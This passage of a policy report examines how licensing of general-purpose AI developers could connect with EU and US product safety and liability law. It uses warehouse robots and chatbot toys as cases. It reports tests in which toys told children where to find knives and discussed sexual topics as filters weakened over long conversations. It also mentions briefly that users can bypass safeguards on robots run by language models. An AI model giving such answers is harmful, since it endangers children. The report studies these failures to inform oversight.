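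Article 25(4) contains no such exception. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explicitly cover AI models and add breaches of both Article 25 duties to the list of offences. For most companies, the maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

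Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends letting suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) too. The paper belongs to the same company-backed series as CERRE's paper on evolving AI systems, and some of the backers would benefit from the change, but its argument is serious. A supplier may not know that its model is inside a high-risk product, and if the duties are too uncertain, it may refuse to sell to makers of such products. A medical device company might then have to use a worse model. As a safeguard, Schnurr proposes that a supplier should not be able to rely on its own prohibition if it advertised the model for high-risk uses, or knew about such a use and accepted it.

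The safeguard would apply to a supplier that ignored a customer it knew about. But it would give suppliers less reason to ask what their customers build, because those that don't ask are less likely to know. A stricter version would also remove the protection from suppliers that could easily have discovered the use, for instance from a customer's name or the content of its requests.

Long supply chains make the duty harder to apply. The robot's maker might rent the planner's model from a cloud company and have no contract with the developer that trained it. Read literally, Article 25(4) calls for an agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and each supplier, including suppliers the maker can't identify. Schnurr prefers that the maker ask the cloud company for information and the cloud company ask the developer. This is more practical, but Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what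 the developer would owe the cloud company, so the request could fail when it reaches the developer, which has the information.

Publishers of open-weight general-purpose models don't benefit from the open-source exemption in Article 25(4), so formally they owe a written agreement to anyone who builds a high-risk system on their model. They can hardly sign one with a company that downloads the model and never contacts them. If Schnurr's view prevails and the duty depends on a direct contract, they owe that company no agreement. A publisher whose model is too small to count as general-purpose also owes none, because the exemption then applies. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of open-weight models without systemic risk don't have to prepare documentation for companies that build on them. The maker of the second robot will therefore often depend on whatever the publisher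 chose to put online.

The third robot's maker is in a somewhat better position. Article 25 won't cover machinery, but Article 53 should still help, since it binds the model's provider whatever the customer builds. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the tasks the model is for, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and some information about the training data.

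Test results and known failure modes are not on that list. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give customers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", which a demanding regulator could read as including both. The robot's maker would learn from a minimal document how long an instruction can be, but not how often the model fails to retain the information that an aisle is closed.

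### AI toys that told children where to find knives

Talking toys are the clearest real case of a general-purpose model causing trouble inside a product. *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), a report by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, covers four toys with built-in chatbots: Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket), FoloToy's Kumma (a teddy bear), Miko 3 and Robot MINI. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, companies marketed the toys to children aged 3 to 12. Three of the four relied at least partly on a version of ChatGPT, and the group couldn't test one of them properly.

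The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult subjects. Some toys told them where a child could find matches or knives. Kumma, which did worst, explained how to light a match. Combs (2025) reports that it also sometimes discussed sexually explicit topics in depth in conversations longer than ten minutes.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies soon after the group published its findings, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a while and carried out a safety audit. By December the bear was on sale again, and the researchers found it no longer gave the worst answers, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

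The law had little to do with this. American toy makers must have an accredited laboratory test their products against a federal standard, but the standard covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and lead, not what a toy says. The federal children's privacy law applies to the recordings a toy collects but doesn't cover its answers. European toy law requires that toys not endanger children's health in foreseeable use, and an authority might stretch that to cover a toy that lists places to find knives. The EU regulation that will replace the current directive in August 2030 explicitly mentions children's mental health.

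The model supplier had the strongest sanction, because it could cut off the toy maker's access, but it was an advocacy group that found the problem. In March 2026 the same group reported that more than 20 children's toys ran on models that their developers had not approved for children. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, major AI companies asked toy developers only for an email address and a credit card, and the researchers built chatbots for teddy bears in 15 minutes. Prohibiting a use in the terms of use therefore didn't prevent it, which is a reason to be wary of letting suppliers avoid their duties by adding a similar prohibition.

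The problem remained a year after the first tests. Two of the seven toys the group tested for its 2026 report gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on separate tests by NBC News, in which a plush cat described massacres in graphic detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online shops, while Amazon was still selling it at the time. California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) on the toy industry blog toynews-online.biz.

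These tests involved few toys, and the researchers deliberately raised difficult subjects, so the results don't show how often an ordinary child hears such answers or whether any child was hurt. They do show a kind of failure that neither regime is designed to find. In both years, safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A developer that tests its model with single questions can miss this, and so can a laboratory that checks whether the bear's eyes come off. One likely cause is that the toy maker's standing instructions come at the start of a conversation and lose influence as more text follows them. A robot's planner could have the same weakness if it receives the instruction to keep clear of aisle 12 at the start of an eight-hour shift, and its maker should test for that.

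### Tests of robots that run on general-purpose models

Toys can only talk, but several research groups have tested similar models that control a body, mostly in simulation or with small machines.

In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Butter-Bench. Its researchers connected leading language models to a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and tested them on parts of a household errand, bringing someone the butter. The tasks included finding the right package, detecting whether the person had moved, waiting until they had taken the butter, and planning a route in several steps. The best models completed 40% of the tasks, compared with an average of 95% for people controlling the same robot. The models had the most trouble with spatial planning and with interpreting what people wanted. Extra training for physical reasoning didn't improve the score.

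Models have improved a lot since then, so the 40% is probably out of date. The comparison is still useful because the same models already outscored most people on many written tests. A developer's mathematics or coding scores would have been a poor guide to how its model handled a small errand in an office.

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues published the same month, is more relevant to the robot with the open-weight controller. The researchers took vision-language-action models that completed about 95% of a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks and changed one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position or the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera angle or starting position cut the success rate to below 30%. Changing the wording made little difference, and further tests suggested that this was because the models largely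 ignored their instructions.

A manufacturer that mounts its camera a few centimetres lower than the model's publisher did could therefore make a good controller perform badly. The publisher's 95% figure would be accurate for its own robot but would not apply to the manufacturer's. Fine-tuning on the manufacturer's own recordings should recover much of the loss, but only tests on the finished machine can show how much.

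A third group, Yin and colleagues, tested whether robots would refuse dangerous orders. Their benchmark, SafeAgentBench (December 2024), contains 750 simulated household tasks, many of them hazardous, including some that could start a fire. Of the nine agent designs they tried, even the most cautious refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed. Changing the language model didn't noticeably help. If that is still true of newer models, a regulator couldn't make such robots safe just by approving the models that run them. Other researchers have shown that hostile users can bypass the safeguards on robots run by language models.

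Most of the failures in these studies, such as dropping the butter or not finding the right shelf, would have harmed nobody. The failure rates therefore can't be compared with the machinery limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. The studies are much better evidence that a model's performance changes with the robot's body and surroundings, so somebody has to test the three together.

### Whether the manufacturer's responsibility is enough

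Many lawyers would reply that there is no gap, because product law already makes one company responsible for everything in the machine. The robot's maker chose the planner, and it can't legally sell the robot unless it can show that the robot is safe with that planner. They would add that dividing responsibility between the maker and the planner's supplier would let each blame the other, leaving an injured packer worse off than with one company to hold responsible.

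This is a good argument about who should pay. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it a little stronger. The directive treats software as a product, can make the supplier of a faulty component liable alongside the manufacturer, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. But courts apply these rules after someone has been hurt, and a manufacturer still needs to be able to find the faults it will be liable for.

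A robot maker can learn a good deal about a planner built on a supplier's model without examining the model's internals. Suppose it sends the planner 3 million varied test instructions at one cent each. The total of $30,000 is affordable even for a fairly small company. If none of the resulting plans is dangerous, the maker can be 95% confident that the planner produces a dangerous plan less than once per million instructions. But a fleet of 1,000 robots that each receive 100 instructions an hour would reach a million instructions in ten hours, so it could still produce up to one dangerous plan every ten hours on average. The result also depends on how well the test instructions represent those the robots will receive, and the maker has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

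Releasing a model's parameters would help manufacturers less than one might expect. The maker of the second robot has all 7 billion parameters and still can't tell from them when the controller will fail. Manufacturers most lack other companies' experience with the model. A frontier developer may have heard from a drone company that its model confuses left and right in long instructions. A robot maker using the same model would want to know that before its robot makes the mistake in use. The developer could share the warning without releasing the model's parameters, but for machinery no law clearly requires it to.

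An authority isn't much better placed than the manufacturer. Even for products that the AI Act covers directly, Article 74(13), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the authority see a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

The reply also depends on someone being able to find the manufacturer. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with advice for people in a self-harm crisis. Nobody could find out who made it. An authority can pursue the importer or the shop, but neither is likely to know which model the toy uses. If someone could find out which company runs the model, that company might be able to identify the toy's account and disable it.

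Responsibility alone is enough only to the extent that the manufacturer can limit the harm without understanding the model. The maker of the robot with the remote planner can cap the robot's speed, keep it out of aisle 12 with a written rule and fit a laser scanner. None of these measures depends on what the planner does, so the reply is mostly right for that robot. The open-weight controller is a harder case because it produces the movements directly. A scanner can stop the robot when someone comes close, but it can't detect whether the arm is about to put a heavy box on the edge of a shelf.

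The reply is weakest for the toy bear, because its answers are themselves the hazard and an engineer can't write a rule that lists every sentence a child shouldn't hear. The maker has to rely on a second learned component to filter the model's answers, and that filter may fail in the same long conversations.

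## Ways to connect developer licensing with product approval

The maker of a warehouse robot answers for a planner that it can test only from outside, while a licensing regulator could inspect the planner's developer without ever seeing a robot. Lawmakers could connect the two regimes in at least four ways:

| Design | How it works | Closest working precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | The licence covers the model, and the manufacturer proves everything about the product | The EU's present rules for machinery |
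| Component file | The developer discloses limits and test results to the manufacturer or, in confidence, to its assessor | Master files for medical devices |
| Limited reliance | A licence counts as evidence on a few named matters | Cybersecurity under the EU's AI Act |
| Certified component | An assessor approves the model for stated uses | Aircraft engines |

No law or bill seems to compare these designs, so the comparison and its conclusions are this report's own analysis.

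### Keeping the regimes separate

Europe's arrangement for machinery is already close to this, because the AI Office, which supervises the model's developer, has to exchange very little information with the people responsible for the robot. The main American bills, which don't seem to deal with machines or devices, would probably lead to the same result.

Many proposals assume that developer licensing and product approval will be separate, though few people campaign for this. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the US Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. The groups called these requests a minimum, and none of the requests involves the regulators of products that contain those models.

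Separation makes it clear which company an injured packer should pursue, and officials who worry about engineered pathogens don't have to learn about braking distances. Its main weakness is that knowledge of faults doesn't pass from one system to the other. Suppose a developer's testers notice that the planner's model tends to stop following a standing instruction after about 2,000 messages. A licensing regulator might record this as harmless because nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe. The robot's maker would learn of the fault only when, late in a shift, a robot entered a closed aisle it had been told to avoid.

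A robot maker that uses an adapted open-weight model as its controller loses less, because it has its own copy of the model. But the model's publisher may be too small to need a licence, so the robot maker may be the only company under supervision.

### A component file

Medical-device regulators have a tested way for a supplier to share secrets with an assessor without revealing them to its customer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 814* (2015) defines a master file as a "reference source that a person submits to FDA", which may describe a component, a process or a factory. According to FDA's *Device Master Files*, the agency set up the system because suppliers would let it review confidential information but might not want device makers to see it. One file can support many products, such as all the devices that one company sterilises by the same method.

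A similar system for the robot's planner might work like this:

1. The developer writes a file on a fixed version of the model, with its known failures, its test results and the conditions of each test.
2. It sends the file to the assessor or to a public authority.
3. It gives the robot's maker a letter that allows the assessor to use the file for that robot.
4. The assessor reads the file alongside the maker's own risk assessment and asks the maker to deal with any weakness that matters in a warehouse.
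5. The developer warns the maker before it changes the model, and updates the file.

Several details of the American system would suit AI models. Once the FDA has approved a client's product, the supplier can't withdraw its permission to use the file. A developer in a dispute with the robot's maker therefore couldn't withdraw its evidence, although it could still cut off access to the model. The FDA may also inspect the supplier's premises. It tells suppliers to notify clients before making changes, because a client could otherwise sell a device that differs from the approved one.

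The design has some official support. The FDA has proposed voluntary master files for generative AI devices, and under the AI Act's version, the developer has a supplier's duty to inform the manufacturer directly.

Its main weakness is that a file can be nearly useless, because the FDA has no specific requirements for its contents. The FDA rejects files without substance or confidential information, but a developer could still describe its model's coding ability at length and leave out how the model handles closed aisles. Regulators would need to set minimum contents. The AI Act's list for suppliers whose systems become high-risk, which includes failure modes and access for testing, would be a good start.

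Europe also has no single body that would receive such files. The FDA receives every American application for device approval, but most European machines never go to an assessor. If frozen networks don't count as self-evolving, the warehouse robot won't either, so nobody would read a confidential file about its planner. For machines like this, the developer would have to give the maker a version that the maker is allowed to read. The AI Office could hold the secret parts in case of an accident.

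Secrecy can be unfair to the maker even when there is an assessor. The FDA warns that an incomplete or inaccurate file may harm the client's application, so a small company could fail because of a document it has never seen. The assessor should at least tell the maker what to change, such as making the robot send the planner the list of closed aisles every hour.

For an open-weight model, the publisher could post the file next to the parameters. The robot's maker would most want to know where the cameras were in the publisher's tests, since moving a camera slightly can ruin this kind of controller's performance. But the file would describe the model before the maker fine-tuned it, so the maker would have to repeat the important tests. A university that earns nothing from its model also has little reason to write a file.

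### Relying on a licence for named matters

The EU already lets companies use compliance with one law to satisfy a small part of another. Under a rule added to the AI Act in July 2026, if a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, authorities also treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements, and it is not evidence about the system's accuracy or training data.

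Nobody appears to have proposed the same for developer licences, but the technique would transfer easily. Machinery law requires the robot's maker to protect the control system against tampering. When the planner runs remotely, part of that protection is on the developer's servers, which a small company could not realistically inspect. A licensing regulator would inspect them anyway. The maker and its assessor could accept the regulator's findings on the servers and concentrate on the robot's own connection. They could also accept its findings on the developer's version records and procedures for investigating incidents. The maker would still have to provide all the evidence about routes, people and braking.

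The main weakness is that people will assume the licence covers more than it does. A brochure calling the planner "government-licensed" would impress buyers who don't know that the regulator never assessed route planning. Lawmakers could ban such advertising, much as Britain will ban calling an unauthorised car "self-driving".

Manufacturers also have to stop relying on a developer's licence when it ends. If a regulator suspends the licence after a break-in, every manufacturer that relied on it needs new evidence immediately. Careful manufacturers would keep a fallback, such as a simple planner with written rules.

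A developer's licence is of almost no use to the maker of a robot with an open-weight controller. Anyone can download the parameters, so the developer's server security hardly matters. The important risk is that an intruder could replace the copy on the robot, and only the robot's maker can prevent that.

### Certifying the model for stated uses

An aircraft maker that stays within a certified engine's limits doesn't have to repeat the engine's tests. A certificate for the planner's model might similarly cover "route planning for indoor vehicles of up to one tonne, at up to 2 metres a second, with an independent means of stopping". A robot maker would then only have to show that its robot stayed within those limits. This would help small companies most.

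No one seems to have made a serious proposal to certify general-purpose models separately from the products that use them. The closest is the British suggestion to approve driving systems separately from cars, but officials would still validate the system in the vehicle.

The main weakness is that nobody can measure the limits that matter, because how dangerous a route is depends on the warehouse. The workload would also be very large. If a developer wanted certificates for 20 uses and released a new version every two months, assessors would have to issue 120 certificates a year for one model. If each certificate took three months, it would arrive a month after the developer had replaced the version it covered.

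A certificate would be even less useful for an adapted open-weight model, because it would cover one exact set of parameters and the maker changes those when it fine-tunes the model. The maker would then need a new certificate for its own version and would save very little.

Certification works better for a component with a narrow, measurable task. Machinery law already treats person detectors as components to be certified when a company sells them separately as safety devices.

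### Which design could leave nobody accountable

The table shows who would be responsible if a robot entered an aisle it should have avoided and hit a packer.

| Design | Bought planner | Adapted open-weight controller |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | The robot's maker, even if it couldn't have found the fault | The robot's maker |
| Component file | The robot's maker, and the developer if its file was false or incomplete | The robot's maker, which changed the model after the publisher wrote the file |
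| Limited reliance | The robot's maker for the route, the developer for a break-in at its servers | The robot's maker |
| Certified component | Possibly nobody, if a certificate replaces the maker's own proof | Possibly nobody, if the maker relied on a certificate that no longer fits the model |

Certification is the only design that could leave nobody accountable, and it could do so only if lawmakers let the certificate replace the manufacturer's duty to prove that the whole product is safe. The robot's maker could then say that it bought a certified planner. The developer could say that its tests covered four-hour shifts and the robot had been running for eight hours. The assessor could say that it examined everything it received, and the Court of Justice's ruling on breast implants suggests that an assessor's duties don't go much further. If someone had adapted the model, its publisher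 could also say that the model was no longer its own.

The other designs avoid this because the manufacturer stays responsible for the finished product. The best arrangement is probably to keep that rule, require a component file for general-purpose models in machines that could injure people, and accept a licence as evidence of server security and little else. Separate regimes are enough when written rules and simple devices keep a machine safe whatever its model does.

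### Links that every design needs

Whichever design lawmakers choose, they need rules on four things. Current laws and bills contain parts of each:

| Link | Nearest existing rule or proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | California's public report before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model | Early warning for companies that build products on the model |
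| Incident reports in both directions | The AI Office's duty to forward some reports to national authorities | Reports about physical products |
| Power over every product with a faulty model | Emergency orders in the US bills | Ordinary injuries, and a list of the products |
| No effect of a licence on product law | Protection for stronger state laws in the US bills | A rule about product law itself |

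**Model changes.** California's report covers a model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. A robot maker would learn from it that a new version existed, but not whether it planned routes differently. The July bill gave officials 180 days to define a "substantial" modification, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A definition written for catastrophic risks could easily leave out a change that triples a robot's trips through the packing aisles.

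The developer could meet product makers' simpler needs by giving them 90 days' notice of any new version and keeping the old one running in the meantime. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, and the robot could fall back on written rules while it applied.

**Incident reports.** Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that developers' duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office depends entirely on what counts as "serious". New York's law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but a deadline is of little use if developers don't know what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the US still has no settled definition of a "critical" cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents.

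The EU has one channel between regulators. When the provider of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises reports a serious incident, the Office must promptly forward the information to the national authority where the provider is based. But the Office doesn't supervise AI systems in products, so this channel doesn't cover robots or toys. The EU also allows what the Office learns from investigating AI systems to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could prevent a machinery authority from using it.

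Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose collecting structured reports from both developers and downstream users, as regulators in healthcare and transport have long done. The benefit comes from pooling the reports. Suppose 50 manufacturers build on the same model, and each has one unexplained near miss a year. Each manufacturer would probably blame a sensor, but an authority receiving all 50 reports would see almost one a week. It could connect them only if every report included the model and version. Nannini and colleagues already advise companies that provide AI agents to list each agent's actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The model version could go on the same list.

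Licensing regulators also have to warn product-safety authorities. If a developer tells its licensing regulator that a model forgets old instructions, the regulator should tell the authorities for machinery, toys and medical devices.

The July FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power to suspend a model, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes as unique. Using the power requires a catastrophic risk, and a planning model that caused one broken leg a month would fall far short of that. Product authorities can act on such injuries, but only one product at a time, and they don't know which other products use the same model. Manufacturers should therefore record the model in their technical files, and developers should ask customers whether they are building a physical product. For open-weight models, the manufacturers' records would have to be enough.

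Switching off a faulty model isn't always the safest response. A warehouse robot can stop where it is, but patients may depend on software that helps them manage their insulin. The licensing regulator should be able to order a return to the previous version, after consulting product authorities if there is time. The AI Office already has to notify the national authority before restricting or withdrawing an AI system.

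**No displacement.** American lawmakers have concentrated on whether federal bills would displace state law. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws, with exceptions for general law and the protection of minors. That override could have survived even if a court had struck down the bill's federal duties. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

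That still doesn't settle whether a company could use a federal licence as a defence before the FDA or in court. Lawmakers could settle it by stating that a licence doesn't satisfy any requirement of product law, and that the lack of one doesn't make a product unlawful. The second provision matters because most models that run on robots' own hardware are far too small to need a licence.

### Product liability as a backstop

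When prevention fails, an injured person can go to court. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers robots sold before then.

Suppose remote planning software sends a robot into a closed aisle, where the robot breaks a packer's leg. The software counts as a component because the robot can't do part of its job without it. Kiefer's *Software providers beware* explains that it makes no difference whether software is installed on a device or supplied as a service. If the software made the robot defective, the packer can claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the software's supplier. No contract between the two companies can reduce the claim, though they may divide the cost between themselves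 afterwards.

The packer has to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company doesn't. It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the packer may only need to show that a defect is likely. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

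They also have defences. The planner's supplier isn't liable if the fault lies in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions to the supplier. Unless national law excludes this defence, either company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Makers of neural networks will be tempted to use this argument because their systems' errors are hard to predict. Shared incident reports would weaken it, because a company can hardly call a fault undiscoverable if another manufacturer had already reported it.

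A licence would be a poor defence against liability for a defective product. European Union law exempts a company from liability if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but a licensing regulator is unlikely to require a planner to enter closed aisles.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its author developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A packer injured by a robot that runs on a university's open-source model can therefore usually claim only from the robot's maker. A company that publishes a model to attract customers might not be exempt, but it could argue that the robot maker's fine-tuning caused the fault.

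The directive also covers cases where nobody can find the manufacturer, as with the plush toy that gave a self-harm reply. If a shop can't name either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of being asked, the shop is liable. Online marketplaces can be liable in the same way under certain conditions.

However, compensation can't replace checks before sale, because courts award it only after certain kinds of damage. They don't award it for a near miss, or for crushed stock that a business uses only for work. A child who hears where to find knives has a claim only if an injury follows, though injury can include medically recognised psychological harm.

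Most claims also expire ten years after the product first went on sale or into use. A substantial modification restarts the period, but few software updates meet the narrow definition of that term in machinery law. If the maker installs a faulty update in year nine and it injures someone in year eleven, the victim may have no claim under the directive unless a court treats the update as a separate product.

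Liability is a weak incentive when accidents are rare. If robots cause one serious injury in every 100,000 robot-years, and each injury costs $200,000 in compensation, a maker with 1,000 robots in use would expect to pay $2,000 a year. Liability alone wouldn't persuade it to spend $30,000 retesting the planner after each model update. A developer whose model ran in 500 such fleets would expect to pay $1 million a year if it covered every claim. Making developers liable for faulty components therefore gives a stronger incentive to the company best able to fix the model.

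Some American lawmakers want to move in this direction. The SAFE AI draft includes liability for developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated another draft bill in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### Cost, competition and expertise

A component file could lower testing costs for small manufacturers, who could reasonably object that they can't afford these requirements. A company that spends $30,000 retesting its planner for each of six model versions a year already pays $180,000. If 200 manufacturers use the same model and $20,000 of each company's tests are identical, together they spend $4 million per version on tests that the developer could run once. The developer would pass on its costs, but each manufacturer should still pay much less.

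The greater danger for small companies is that a developer decides serving them isn't worth the effort and uses its terms of use to ban its model from physical products. Regulators can at least reduce the paperwork. The European Union lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form under the AI Act, which notified bodies must accept, and the Commission could copy this into machinery law. The Commission shouldn't exempt small companies from testing the finished robot, because it can injure people as badly as a large company's robot can.

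Another objection is that manufacturers would feel pressure to buy only from licensed developers. Insurers and warehouse chains might insist on a licence even where a small specialised model planned routes better. A rule against displacing product law would stop authorities from requiring a licence, but private buyers could still require one. Manufacturers should therefore be able to use other evidence, such as an independent security audit, to prove what a licence would prove. Some pressure would remain, and part of it would be reasonable, since anyone who buys a remote planner should care whether intruders can reach it.

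Developers may complain about answering the same questions for a licensing regulator, several product assessors and hundreds of customers. The European Union's legislators had a similar concern when they told the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. A component file would also reduce repeated work for suppliers, because many assessors could use the same one. Much of the remaining work only looks like duplication, because the tests measure different things. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not show whether it retains the information that aisle 12 is closed.

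The objection about expertise is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that mandatory evaluation before release works only if evaluators have enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Product authorities would face the same problem with component files. Limited reliance would require the least of them, because they would accept another regulator's findings. Certification would be the most demanding option, since assessors would need to understand both the model and every stated use.

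Sharing specialists would help more than having each authority hire its own. The AI Office can already appoint experts from national authorities for its own investigations, and national authorities can seek advice from the AI Act's scientific panel, although they may have to pay for it. Lawmakers could extend both arrangements to machinery. In the United States, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could eventually advise product regulators, but their clients will be the developers, and few auditors are likely to know much about warehouse robots.
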